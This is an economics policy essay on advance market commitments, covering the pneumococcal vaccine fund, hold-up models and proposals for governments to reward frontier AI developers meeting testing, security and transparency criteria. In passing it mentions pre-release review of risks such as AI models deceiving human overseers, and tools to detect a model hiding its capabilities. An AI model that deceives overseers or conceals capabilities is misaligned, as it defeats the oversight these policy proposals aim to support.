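# Advance market commitments as a model for rewarding safer frontier AI suppliers

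## What an advance market commitment is and what is proposed for frontier AI

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a buyer's binding promise, made before firms invest in production, to buy or subsidise any product that meets set criteria. Economists developed the idea for vaccines against diseases of poor countries, where firms expected too little revenue to justify the research or the factories. Its main test so far is a $1.5 billion fund that five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged in 2007 for a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia.

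Governments could try something similar with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A group of allied governments would jointly promise in advance to buy AI only from developers that meet defined requirements for testing, security and transparency, or to pay those developers more than others. It is unclear how far the reasoning for vaccines applies to AI, because vaccine makers' customers had hardly any money, whereas frontier AI developers already sell to businesses and consumers around the world.

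### Push funding, pull mechanisms and the AMC's neighbours

Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for work whatever the result, while pull funding pays only when someone delivers a result. With push funding, the funder has to choose among teams that know more about their own prospects than it does, and it loses the money when a project fails. Pull funding leaves both the choice and the risk with the firms. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, treat pull funding as an addition to grants rather than a replacement for them.

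The best-known pull mechanism is the prize, a fixed sum for whoever reaches a stated goal. The Center for Global Development's *Making Markets for Vaccines*, a 2005 report from a Washington think tank, has a chapter titled "A market not a prize", and the difference matters for AI too. A prize usually goes to one winner, and after that nobody has a reason to bring out something better. It also pays for a product that meets the competition's rules even if no one wants to use it. An AMC pays per unit, and only when a user chooses the product, so a better product that arrives later can take sales from the earlier one.

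In an offtake agreement, the buyer commits to buying a future quantity from a named supplier at an agreed price if the supplier delivers it. Frontier, the carbon removal fund that Stripe launched in 2022, calls itself an AMC but does much of its buying this way. Governments also place ordinary advance orders with firms they have picked. In 2020 the United States promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators licensed or authorised it. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, think the contract gave Pfizer good incentives. But a rival with an equally good vaccine had no claim on that money. Such an order differs little from an offtake agreement, and in both cases the buyer picks the supplier at the start.

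The term has sometimes been used more loosely. The Center for Global Development expected a commitment for a nearly finished vaccine to take the form of contracts with named suppliers, and reserved the open offer for vaccines not yet invented. Levine, in *Advance Market Commitments*, defines the instrument more narrowly, as an open offer to any company with an eligible product. The narrower definition suits the AI case better, because a government that wants safer suppliers has no good reason to choose them in advance.

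The purchase condition is furthest from an AMC. It is a rule that the buyer will buy only from suppliers who meet its criteria, with no extra payment. The buyer promises neither a price nor a quantity, so a supplier who meets the criteria can compete for contracts but may win none.

Levine divides an AMC into four elements. Someone has to guarantee the money, possibly for many years. Someone has to write a target product profile, which lists the properties a product must have to qualify and has to be strict enough to exclude poor products without deterring innovators. A body that both buyer and seller regard as competent and unbiased has to judge whether a product fits the profile. Drug regulators already do this for medicines, but she notes that sponsors would have to create such a body for most other products. Finally, the terms have to set a high price for the first units and a ceiling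 on the price once the fund has run out.

### From Kremer and Glennerster to the 2005 report

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*, building on papers Kremer wrote in 2000. They had in mind diseases that lacked an effective vaccine, such as malaria. Donors would top up the price of any new vaccine that met technical benchmarks, provided the firm kept its own price close to the cost of production.

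In 2003 the Center for Global Development brought together economists, lawyers, public health specialists and people from the drug industry to turn a book proposal into a contract that a finance ministry could sign. Kremer, Ruth Levine and Alice Albright chaired the group. Its April 2005 report included draft contract terms and a worked example for malaria, in which sponsors guarantee $15 for each of the first 200 million treatments. The country receiving the vaccine pays $1 of this and the sponsors pay the other $14. This $14 is the top-up, the amount a sponsor pays on each unit above the price the ordinary buyer pays. After the first 200 million treatments, the firm must go on supplying at about $1. An independent committee decides whether a vaccine qualifies. The total of $3 billion was roughly what a new medicine earned in rich countries, and the Center for Global Development stressed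 that sponsors would owe nothing if no vaccine appeared.

The working group had no earlier AMC to study, so it looked for similar arrangements. The closest was in the United Kingdom, which announced in 1996 that it would tender for a meningitis C vaccine, then at an early stage of development. It issued the tender, for 18 million doses, in 1999. Wyeth Lederle had a licensed vaccine by that October and received the largest contract, for about 10 million doses, and two other firms shared the rest. The case is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the British authorities also helped with clinical trials and sped up their reviews, and nobody can say how much the promised purchase contributed on its own.

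According to the Center for Global Development's *Advance Market Commitment* page, the G7 finance ministers agreed in June 2005 that such commitments could be a powerful incentive. The pneumococcal fund grew out of this political interest.

### The hold-up problem

Firms neglected these vaccines partly because of poverty and partly because of the hold-up problem, in which a firm invests too little because it expects buyers to force its price down once it has invested.

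Suppose a firm must spend 60 to develop a product worth 100 to its only buyer, and supplying the product then costs nothing. If they negotiate the price after the firm has spent the 60, the firm would accept any positive sum rather than walk away. The buyer knows this, and with equal bargaining power they settle on 50. The firm foresees that it would lose 10, so it never invests, and a product worth 40 more than it costs is never made. If the buyer instead promises beforehand to pay 70, the firm invests and gains 10, and the buyer gains 30. Any promised price between 60 and 100 would leave both better off than having no product.

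But the promise has to be binding. Once the firm has spent its 60, the buyer would do better to break the promise and bargain down to 50, and a firm that suspects this will not spend the money. Kremer and colleagues therefore assume in their formal model that the donor puts the money in an escrow account and cannot use it for anything else. They find that if the donor could spend the money elsewhere, an AMC that simply adds a subsidy to each unit would give the firm no reason to invest.

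Drug companies knew the problem well. "Our worst nightmare would be to discover a vaccine for AIDS," a senior executive told the Center for Global Development, adding that the company would have to give it away. Public buyers bought most vaccines for poor countries, and they were good at their job of getting the lowest price. The same report describes Project Bioshield, which gave the US government authority to spend nearly $6 billion on medicines and other defences against biological attack but did not commit it to any particular price. A company that developed one of these products would still have faced a buyer free to bargain, and the authority to spend expired after five years, before many of the products could be ready. Firms told the working group that the law did not go far enough.

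### The Kremer, Levin and Snyder model

A binding promise of money can still fail, depending on how the buyer pays it out. Kremer and colleagues show this with a model in which a donor buys vaccines from a firm on behalf of a poor country. The firm invests first and bargains with the donor afterwards.

P(Q) is the value to the donor of one more unit when the firm already has the capacity to supply Q units a year. The cost of producing a unit is c, the yearly cost of the capacity behind it is κ, and the firm's share of the gains from bargaining is β, between 0 and 1. A donor who owned the firm would add capacity until P(Q) = c + κ, where one more unit is worth what it costs. A separate firm pays all of κ but keeps only the share β of what the capacity yields, so it stops earlier, where P(Q) = c + κ/β. If β is one quarter, the firm invests as if capacity cost four times as much as it does.

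A fund that adds a fixed subsidy to each unit sold until the money runs out does not lead a monopolist to build more capacity. The World Bank and GAVI, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, had written this design into the framework for the pneumococcal fund. For example, if a fund holds 120 and pays a subsidy of 4 a dose, a factory that makes 30 doses a year uses up the fund in one year, and a factory that makes 10 uses it up in three. The firm collects 120 either way. If the money left in the fund earns interest, the firm loses nothing by waiting, so it builds the small factory it would have built anyway.

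The donor can fix this by tying payments from the fund to supply. The donor sets a target, say 30 doses a year, and a firm that supplies a third of the target can draw at most a third of the fund. The small factory now brings in 40 instead of 120, and a larger one becomes worth building. The pneumococcal pilot adopted a similar rule on the advice of a group of economists that included the three who developed the model. A stricter version, the forcing contract, pays only if the firm supplies exactly the amount the donor specifies.

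The table illustrates the size of the effect by applying the formulas of Kremer and colleagues to invented figures: P(Q) = 13 − Q, c = 1, κ = 2 and β = ¼. All sums of money are yearly equivalents, and the gains are net of costs.

| Arrangement | Capacity | Fund | Firm's gain | Donor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 4 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Plain subsidy per unit | 4 | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| Fund tied to supply | 8 | 32 | 8 | 40 |
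| Forcing contract | 10 | 18 | 2 | 48 |

The plain subsidy leaves the donor worse off than promising nothing. The donor sets aside 32, recovers three quarters of it through a stronger position in the later bargaining, and gets no additional vaccine for the rest. If the donor ties the same 32 to supply, capacity doubles. The forcing contract does better still for less money, but the donor must know the firm's costs well enough to name the right quantity. Even after interviews with industry and consultants, the pilot's economists could not narrow the plausible range of production costs very far. When only the firm knows its costs, the best design will often pay a low-cost producer more than it needed, and critics can call the difference a giveaway.

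The plain subsidy still fails in the model with any number of competing firms, as long as interest stays in the fund and the firms use all the capacity they build.

Kremer and colleagues find that neither a permanent subsidy nor a fund tied to supply is worth the donor's money if the firm holds nearly all the bargaining power or if capacity costs very little, because hold-up is then too small to matter. This is their most awkward result for AI, since a frontier developer with many other customers may well have that much bargaining power when it faces a government. If so, advocates of an AMC for frontier models cannot rely on the hold-up problem and need a different reason why developers invest too little in safety. The most likely reason is that most of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who are not paying for it.

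### Close and distant targets

The model also distinguishes technologically close targets, which are near completion and mainly need production capacity, from technologically distant ones, which still have to be invented. Pneumococcal vaccine was close when the pilot began, and malaria vaccine, the subject of the original proposal, was distant.

For a distant target the fund has to be large enough to pay for research as well as capacity. Its fine design matters less, oddly enough. Whether to start a research programme is a yes-or-no decision, and it depends on the total reward and hardly at all on how the money arrives. The plain subsidy that fails to enlarge a factory can therefore succeed in starting a laboratory. A distant target may even cost the donor less, since nobody yet knows what production will cost and the firm has no private knowledge to profit from. (It may know more than the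 donor about whether the science will work, which is a separate difficulty.)

The specification gets harder to write. No one can fully describe a product that does not exist, so a firm might deliver something useless that fits the description. Kremer and colleagues show how this can defeat the fund's purpose. In the earlier example, the fund holds 120 and the firm has a quarter of the bargaining power. If the firm skips the research and delivers a useless product that technically qualifies, the donor must either leave the 120 in escrow forever or agree to a sham sale that releases it. The donor agrees to the sale, and the firm gets 30. Since the firm would get that 30 whether or not it did the research, the fund gives it no reason to do it.

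The proposed solution is to make the country that will use the vaccine pay a small part of the price. A country will not pay even a little for a vaccine that does not work, and the firm gets no subsidy without a sale, so it has to make something useful. This copayment is called a "kill switch" because the country can stop the subsidy by refusing to buy. The decision has to belong to the user because the donor cannot be trusted to stop the subsidy itself.

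Politics still tends to favour close targets. A firm with a product almost ready has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea, and a minister would like results before leaving office. Kremer and colleagues add that when targets are close, firms may also lobby for a specification that fits their own approach and shuts out a rival's. Frontier AI developers could easily do the same, because they know far more about testing their models than any procurement office does.

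### Three forms of the proposal for frontier AI

In the AI proposal, the purchase criteria are the testing, security and transparency requirements that a developer must meet to sell to the buying governments. A public or private assessor decides whether a developer meets them, and a developer that passes is a qualifying supplier. The allied governments that commit to the same criteria form the buying coalition. The coalition's promise can take three forms, which differ considerably in cost and in how much they resemble the vaccine fund.

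The cheapest option is a purchase condition, under which the coalition buys frontier AI only from qualifying suppliers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed something similar in a letter to President Trump on 11 May 2026, after reports that the White House meant to screen frontier models before their release. One of the enforcement measures it suggested was making federal contracts conditional on a completed pre-deployment evaluation and a "greenlight for release". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with the industry on testing, would develop the evaluation methods. The regime would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past twelve months, and frontier developers with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI. Reviewers would assess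 cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, and possibly other risks such as deception of human overseers.

The letter is not an AMC because it contains no promise to buy anything. It gives a developer reason to comply only if the expected profit from government sales exceeds the cost of meeting the criteria. If compliance costs 20 and the developer expects 15 in profit, it will forgo the sales and keep its practices as they are. If it expects 30, it will comply. But the developer has to guess at that profit because the government has fixed neither price nor quantity, which puts it in roughly the same position as the drug companies under Project Bioshield.

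Americans for Responsible Innovation asked that a government body's reviewers step aside while that body is in litigation or a contract dispute with the company under review. Kremer and colleagues warn of a related danger in their work on vaccines. A buyer who also decides who qualifies can put pressure on the supplier by reading the criteria strictly, which would bring back the hold-up problem.

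The administration adopted a milder measure. According to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for frontier models before release. By August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was asking for more than contract terms. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for binding federal safety standards.

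A top-up goes further than a condition. The agency using the AI would pay the ordinary price, and a common fund would add an extra amount for each unit, such as a user licence or a quantity of computation, bought from a qualifying supplier. In the example above, a top-up worth 10 raises the expected 15 to 25, so a developer that would have declined now complies. Developers would probably bear most of the cost of meeting the criteria once per model or once per company, however much the government buys. This cost is more like that of research than of factory space, so a plain top-up might work without the elaborate rules that vaccine capacity required. Where the cost rises with volume, as it could if the criteria required specially secured data centres, the plain subsidy's weakness would return.

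The recent proposal closest to a top-up offers legal protection instead of money. Sam Liccardo, a member of the US House of Representatives, previewed a bill in May 2026 under which CAISI would identify the frontier models that meet the industry's best safety practices. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), companies that comply would have federal protection from state liability law. The treasury would pay nothing for this reward, but people who might have sued under state law could be worse off.

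A top-up would keep some of the vaccine fund's market test, because an agency that pays the ordinary price out of its own budget will not buy a model that does the work badly. The test covers only what the agency can observe. An official can tell whether a model drafts a decent memo, but not whether the developer has protected the model against theft or tested it honestly for dangerous capabilities. The assessor alone would have to judge those points.

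An AMC in the proper sense fits best where the product does not exist yet. The obvious candidates are assurance tools, meaning products and services for testing, auditing, securing or monitoring AI systems. The coalition would publish a profile of a tool it needs, such as a reliable way to detect when a model is hiding what it can do, and promise to buy or subsidise any tool that matched it. This is a distant target, so it would be hard to specify. Its clear advantage over the other two forms is that the sellers would often be small firms facing a few large buyers, the circumstances in which hold-up is a problem. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) sets out how Britain could gain an early lead in this market. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment that many governments support, lists both AMCs and procurement among the positive incentives for AI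 resilience, but leaves the price, quantity and criteria to be worked out.

Each of these proposals concerns a single government. The May 2026 letter to the president asks for action by the United States alone, Liccardo's bill concerns federal and state law, and the British report is about Britain. The full joint version combines the purchase criteria and the assessor from proposals like these with the shared, binding promise from the vaccine fund. Both parts have some support, but combining them needs a separate argument.

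### The argument in five premises

That argument depends on all of the following claims, but their importance varies across the three forms. A purchase condition depends most on the size of government demand, because its only incentive is the threat of lost sales. A top-up can work with less demand if the fund is large. An AMC for assurance tools depends mainly on a good specification and a promise that lasts long enough for someone to invent the tool.

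1. Safety has a gap that buyers can fill. Developers must be leaving some valuable work on testing, security or transparency undone, and a buyer's promise must be able to get it done. For most new products, Levine points out, ordinary demand is enough and an AMC is unnecessary. Independent testing may be an exception: Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a growing need for it with no suitable source of money, although the remedy proposed there is a common fund that the developers themselves would pay into.

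2. The governments' demand is large enough. The profit that a developer expects from selling to the coalition, together with any top-up, has to exceed what it costs to meet the criteria. That cost includes any delay to a release and any sales elsewhere that the developer loses by it.

3. The coalition can specify the criteria and an assessor can verify them. A vaccine either protects against the listed strains or does not, and a clinical trial can find out. "Adequately tested" and "secure" have to become as checkable as that, or nearly so, before money can depend on them.

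4. The coalition can update the criteria without making the promise worthless. AI changes too fast for a profile that stays fixed for ten years. But a developer that spends 20 to meet this year's criteria, and learns next year that it no longer qualifies, has suffered a hold-up in another form.

5. Governments can bind themselves, and can do it together. A promise that the next administration can drop will not move a firm that has to invest today, and Levine notes that many governments, the American one included, cannot make a legally binding commitment of this kind without special legislation. A joint promise multiplies the difficulty by the number of parliaments involved.

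## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment: terms, results and disputes

A committee of thirteen experts chose pneumococcus as the first target for an AMC in early 2006. It had to report in time for that year's G8 summit, and took seven weeks from the appointment of its members to its final recommendation. GAVI later commissioned the consultancy Dalberg to review the scheme's design. Some people interviewed for the review, *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), thought the deadline had favoured vaccines late in development, because those had the most data.

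Wyeth had sold a pneumococcal vaccine for infants in the United States since 2000. It covered seven strains and left out two of the most common in Africa. By 2006 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) was testing a ten-strain vaccine, and Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, was testing one with thirteen. Both firms could expect high prices in rich countries. It was much less clear that they would build enough capacity to supply poor countries as well, and the donors set out to buy this capacity.

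### The terms and one contract

Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion in February 2007, with Italy putting up nearly half. The legal agreements and the launch followed in 2009. The terms worked like this:

1. GAVI estimated that the 73 countries poor enough to qualify for its help would need 200 million doses a year.
2. A firm with a qualifying vaccine offered to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
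3. The firm's share of the 200 million doses determined its share of the fund.
4. The fund paid out that share as a top-up of $3.50 on each early dose, so the firm received $7.00 a dose until its share ran out.
5. After that the firm received only the ordinary price, known as the tail price, which could not exceed $3.50.

In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year. That is 15 per cent of 200 million doses, so each firm secured 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, this tops up the price of about 64 million doses, or 21 per cent of the 300 million each firm would supply over ten years. The table shows what one such contract would bring in if GAVI bought every dose at the ceiling price, ignoring inflation.

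| | First 64 million doses | Other 236 million doses | Whole contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's price per dose | $7.00 | $3.50 | $4.25 on average |
| From the AMC fund | $225m | none | $225m |
| From GAVI and the countries | $225m | $825m | $1,050m |
| Total | $450m | $825m | $1,275m |

The $7.00 price confused many people. It matters less than it seems, because the firm gets its $225 million whatever the size of the top-up. If the top-up had been $1.75, the firm would have received the same money over twice as many doses.

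The contract bound suppliers more tightly than buyers. A firm had to supply up to 30 million doses a year if GAVI asked for them, but GAVI could buy fewer. UNICEF, which bought the vaccine, guaranteed to buy only 20 per cent of the annual contracted amount in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. For a contract of this size, the guarantee covered 13.5 million of 300 million doses.

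The poorest countries paid $0.20 of each $3.50, and GAVI paid the other $3.30. Under earlier plans, the countries would have paid about five times as much. The low copayment made joining easy but weakened the market test, since a health ministry paying $0.20 has little reason to refuse any vaccine that works. Ministries still chose between the two products. In 2012, Senegal turned down GSK's vaccine, which was in surplus, and waited for Pfizer's, which was scarce.

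### Who ran it, and who decided what qualified

The donors relied almost entirely on existing organisations. The World Bank collected their yearly payments, held the money in trust and passed it to GAVI each quarter. It also took the unprecedented step of putting the pledges on its own balance sheet, to reassure firms that remembered governments backing out of earlier plans to buy vaccines. GAVI ran the secretariat and paid most of the tail price from its general budget. UNICEF held the tenders and managed the contracts.

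The World Health Organization (WHO) checked the vaccines through prequalification, its existing procedure for approving products that United Nations agencies may buy. The only new body was the Independent Assessment Committee, which decided whether a vaccine matched the target product profile and could also adjust prices, review progress and settle disputes. By the time of the 2013 evaluation, it had not met since August 2010. Dalberg considered the need for the committee unproven, though some of those interviewed took its inactivity as a sign that things were going well. One of them said such a committee might have mattered more if GAVI, UNICEF and the WHO had been less suited to the job. A coalition buying frontier AI has no body with the WHO's standing to rely on, so its assessor would probably have more to do.

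The target product profile had thirteen requirements, including ones on strain coverage, immune response, packaging and labelling. Seven overlapped with existing prequalification requirements. The most important of the other six was that a vaccine had to cover strains 1, 5 and 14, which ruled out Wyeth's older product.

The profile probably did not change what GSK and Pfizer made. Pfizer's thirteen-strain vaccine entered early trials in 2004 and GSK began its final-stage trials in 2005, but the WHO's advisers did not approve the profile until 2007. It was more useful to firms that came later. An executive at the Serum Institute of India said it helped the company decide which strains to cover. Another manufacturer from a developing country told Dalberg that it planned to exceed the profile, because countries pay the same for either product and will prefer the one that covers more strains.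 So suppliers may exceed a minimum standard if users can see which product is better and are free to choose it.

GSK's vaccine met the written criteria in the detailed profile, but the company still had to wait for the assessor's decision. GSK supplied the vaccine in two-dose vials without preservative, which health workers had to throw away at the end of a session under a WHO rule included in the profile. Earlier multi-dose vaccines without preservative had come freeze-dried, so staff could easily tell them apart. WHO officials worried that people would confuse the new vials with vials that could be kept for later sessions, and they asked for a year-long field study in Kenya. Partly as a result, other countries introduced the vaccine nearly a year late. GSK complained that it had raised the subject in 2007 and had no clear answer before 2009.

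A profile for a less familiar product would have been even harder to write. Several firms were working on protein vaccines, which might protect against nearly all strains. As of 2013, scientists had not yet standardised the tests that would show whether such a vaccine worked, so a buyer could not have specified the results a vaccine had to achieve.

### How binding the promise was

Dalberg judged the guarantees relatively weak in strictly legal and financial terms. Firms could expect revenue of $7.5 billion to $8.5 billion if the programme ran to its full size, but the donors were legally bound to pay only $1.5 billion of that. The top-ups were worth somewhat more than their face value suggests because they came early in each contract. Even so, they made up only 23 per cent of the present value of the first contracts, and the guaranteed purchases made up 6 per cent.

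Everything else depended on countries wanting the vaccine and GAVI being able to pay for it. Snyder, Begor and Berndt calculated in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* that GAVI would have to spend $6.3 billion if firms supplied all 200 million doses a year for ten years. That was about four times the publicized $1.5 billion, and GAVI did not have the money. The cost of the vaccine was a leading cause of GAVI's funding crisis in 2011, and manufacturers could not be confident of being paid until a pledging conference succeeded that June. Even the $1.5 billion was less secure than it looked, because the fund paid a top-up only when GAVI bought a dose.

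Accounts differ on how much the small purchase guarantees mattered. Snyder and colleagues modelled a firm that thinks countries are equally likely to want all 200 million doses or none. Under the pilot's other terms, this firm commits to nothing, but it commits to the full 200 million once UNICEF promises to take its 20, 15 and 10 per cent. GSK and Pfizer, however, told Dalberg that the guarantees were too small to affect their decisions. One plausible explanation is that the modelled firm was close enough to taking part for a small sum to change its decision, while the real firms were not.

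Dalberg also asked four manufacturers about the donors' legally binding pledges. GSK, Pfizer and Panacea Biotec, an Indian firm, called them important to their participation, though all of them would have preferred firm orders. The Serum Institute said the pledges made no difference to its decision to begin research in 2008. Such testimony may be biased, because companies have an incentive to praise a scheme that pays them.

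The firms' actions do not make the AMC's effect much clearer. GSK opened a $411 million plant in Singapore in 2009, with capacity for 300 million doses a year, but it had been planning the plant since 2004, before discussions about this AMC began. The company said it had always counted on large sales to GAVI countries. Pfizer invested more than $100 million in capacity for those countries after the donors announced the AMC, and a Panacea executive said the firm's research effort had effectively tripled, but nobody knows what either firm would have done without the AMC.

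GAVI's experience with the pentavalent vaccine, which protects against five diseases, suggests that a buyer's reputation can partly substitute for a contract. In 2003 UNICEF bought 16 million doses from a single firm, and GAVI forecast, without making a legal commitment, that its purchases would reach 65 million by 2010. For 2011 UNICEF bought 170 million doses, and six firms had won prequalification by then, although two later lost it. The comparison is imperfect, since the pentavalent vaccine is easier to develop and its supply grew more slowly than that of the pneumococcal vaccine. Still, it supports Dalberg's view that firms mainly want to know whether the buyer will pay, and that a legal commitment is worth most to a buyer with no record. Allied governments are in that position because they have no record of buying AI jointly.

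### What happened to coverage and prices

The vaccine spread quickly. Two dozen low-income countries had introduced it by the end of 2012, and Kremer and colleagues report that 60 of the 73 eligible countries had done so by 2016. By 2018 nearly half the children in GAVI countries were getting the full course, a larger share than in the rest of the world. India, by far the biggest of these countries, did not start until 2017, with only a limited programme in five states.

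Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives, and a study that put its cost, at the initial prices, at $83 per year of healthy life gained, which is very cheap by the WHO's standards. How much of the vaccine's benefit is due to the AMC depends on what would have happened without the AMC, and there have been two attempts to assess this by comparison.

Snyder and colleagues found that Wyeth's seven-strain vaccine was first used in a GAVI country nine years after its introduction in industrialised countries. With the newer ten-strain and thirteen-strain vaccines, the delay almost disappeared. But other programmes to speed up the introduction of pneumococcal vaccines began at about the same time, and Snyder and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the advance market commitment from the effects of those programmes.

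The second comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which prevents a diarrhoeal disease and which GAVI bought over roughly the same period without an AMC. For each vaccine, Kremer and colleagues divided coverage in GAVI countries by coverage worldwide, for each year since it was first introduced anywhere. GAVI countries caught up with worldwide coverage almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had caught up at the slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the vaccine, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

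Five years is a large difference, but rotavirus is a doubtful comparison. Christopher Snyder, one of the three economists who made it, had noted in a 2011 paper with Begor and Berndt that a change in funding priorities and early worries about the vaccine's safety in developing countries may have delayed the rotavirus vaccine. GAVI and its partners had also negotiated firm purchase guarantees for rotavirus vaccine with GSK by 2012, so for part of the period the comparison is between two kinds of advance promise. The pneumococcal vaccine also had an extra $1.5 billion behind it, and its faster rollout might reflect only the additional money.

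Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual, so they do not know whether or when firms would have developed the vaccines without the AMC, or what the firms would have charged. They argue that the vaccine is such good value that even a small chance of speeding up adoption would have made the AMC worthwhile. That is a fair argument for buying the vaccine, but it would justify almost any method of buying it. It does not show that the AMC did better than adding the same $1.5 billion to GAVI's ordinary budget would have.

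Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Ernst Berndt, Kremer, Levin and Snyder were all in the group of economists that helped design the pilot, and GAVI commissioned both the Dalberg evaluation and a separate evaluation of the pilot's performance in 2016. The economists disclose their role and are frank about the gaps in the evidence.

Prices fell slowly. In the first two tenders, both firms bid exactly $3.50. The designers had expected competition to push the price down once a third supplier arrived. Dalberg thought this supplier would arrive in about 2017, when at most $435 million of the fund would still be available. The third supplier was the Serum Institute, whose vaccine qualified in 2019, ten years after the launch, when $262 million remained uncommitted. The Institute reportedly planned to charge $2 a dose. GSK and Pfizer had come down to $2.90 by early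 2020, after pressure from purchasers and the public.

It is hard to say how much the AMC helped bring in the Serum Institute, which also received substantial push funding. Kremer and colleagues think the money GAVI held back for later tenders may have been an incentive. But GAVI might have vaccinated more children in the early years if it had offered the whole fund sooner.

### Did the donors pay too much?

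Critics attacked the price from the start. Navarro (2019) collects their objections in *Research Synthesis*, a literature review from the Graduate Institute in Geneva. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained in 2011 that each firm was getting a £137 million subsidy for a vaccine already on sale commercially. Donald Light, a scholar of health policy, thought the $3.50 price ceiling was too high and warned that GAVI had taken on more than it could easily fund. He had argued earlier that the scheme was an advance purchase, which did nothing for research into new vaccines. Another critic, Wilson, argued that UNICEF could have bought the same vaccines for less through its usual purchasing.

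The designers' consultants estimated that a dose cost anywhere from less than $1.00 to more than $3.25 to make, and one of the two firms may have had costs two-thirds lower than the other's. The donors wanted both firms to take part, to prevent a monopoly and to keep supply going if one factory broke down. A single price ceiling high enough for the higher-cost firm was bound to be generous to the other. Dalberg estimated that requiring a second supplier raised the ceiling by 30 to 40 per cent. Even then, a firm with unit costs of $3.00 had only about a 60 per cent chance of finding the offer worthwhile.

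Dalberg then modelled what the two firms were likely to earn, taking a yearly return of 10 to 20 per cent as enough to attract them. In most scenarios the return was within or above that range. Pfizer stood to receive more than $500 million in top-ups on an investment of $100 million to $150 million, and would probably earn over 20 per cent if demand held up. GSK's return was less certain because it had invested more. The model also suggests that a large firm with unit costs of $1.50 would have earned an adequate return from selling 750 million doses at $3.50 with no top-up, but that a firm with unit costs of $3.00 would not. Whether the subsidy was necessary therefore depends largely on cost figures that the companies did not disclose.

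The designers replied that overpaying would only waste some of the donors' money, whereas setting the price too low would leave children without a vaccine that could save their lives. In one calculation by Kremer and colleagues, a price of $3.50 is better than $2 even if the lower price carries only a 4 per cent risk that the firms refuse, although they note that the exact figure depends on what else the donors could do with the savings. They also point out that the cost of making a dose is the wrong measure of what a firm will accept. A firm may hold out for more because it has a factory to pay for, or because it fears that richer countries will demand the same discount. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, was paying $137 a dose in 2019.

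The 4 per cent figure makes sense only if a refusal is final. In an ordinary purchase, a buyer whose offer is refused can return with a better one after a delay of some months. The donors announced one price and chose not to negotiate. They wanted an offer that later firms could also accept, they worried about seeming to favour a company based in a donor country, and both sides had to consider competition law. They also feared that the project would lose momentum if the first offer failed. These reasons are respectable, but by ruling out negotiation the designers created some of the risk they were paying to avoid. Contracts with named suppliers, which the Center for Global Development had envisaged for nearly finished vaccines, would have left room to negotiate.

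The donors probably overpaid at least one of the firms. Kremer and colleagues come close to conceding this when they note that both firms kept supplying at $2.90, which suggests that at least one would have accepted less at the start. One critic, a former Médecins Sans Frontières staff member, told Dalberg that they could accept one manufacturer profiting from a cheaper process, as long as competition eventually forced it to lower its prices or lose business.

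### What the pilot tested

The pilot tested whether a promise of money could get more of a nearly finished product to people who would otherwise have waited years for it. A commitment to buy new assurance tools would be an AMC for something nobody has invented yet, which the pilot did not test.

The pilot also did not test whether an advance market commitment can make a firm produce a safer version of a product it already sells at a profit, which is closer to what a coalition would ask of frontier AI developers. GSK and Pfizer had to make more vaccine and sell it cheaply, but they did not have to change how they developed it. The closest the pilot came to requiring such a change was its list of strains that a vaccine had to cover, and both firms had designed vaccines that met this requirement before it existed.

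One partial exception is that by 2013 Pfizer was developing a new preservative specifically for GAVI countries, which would let it put several doses in one vial and save refrigerator space. Larger countries had tended to prefer GSK's vaccine because it needed less cold storage, so Pfizer stood to gain sales. A profitable company was changing its product to suit poor buyers, which is encouraging for the AI proposal. But buyers can't measure an AI model's security for themselves, as a health ministry can with refrigerator space.

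## Advance purchases of carbon removal

Carbon removal has the same problem in a more extreme form. A company that takes a ton of carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it permanently has nothing to give a customer to use or inspect. The benefit is a slightly smaller rise in temperature, which everybody gets whether they paid or not. Lebling, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Policymaking and governance*, describe carbon removal as above all a global public good.

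Carbon removal has little of the demand that existed for the pneumococcal vaccine, which health ministries wanted even when they could not afford it. Companies that buy carbon removal mostly do so to meet climate targets they set themselves. Hannah Bebbington, who leads the carbon removal fund Frontier, says in DT Next's *Nascent market* that carbon removal has no "natural buyer", and that this made it hard to start a company in the field.

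### What Frontier promises

Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and the consultancy McKinsey launched Frontier in April 2022 with $925 million, according to ESG Today's *Carbon Removal Buyers Group Frontier Announces First $53 Million Offtake Agreement*. In June 2026, Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* announced a second round of funding from a group that includes Stripe, Google, Shopify and the AI developer Anthropic. This brought the total to $1.8 billion, to be spent by 2040.

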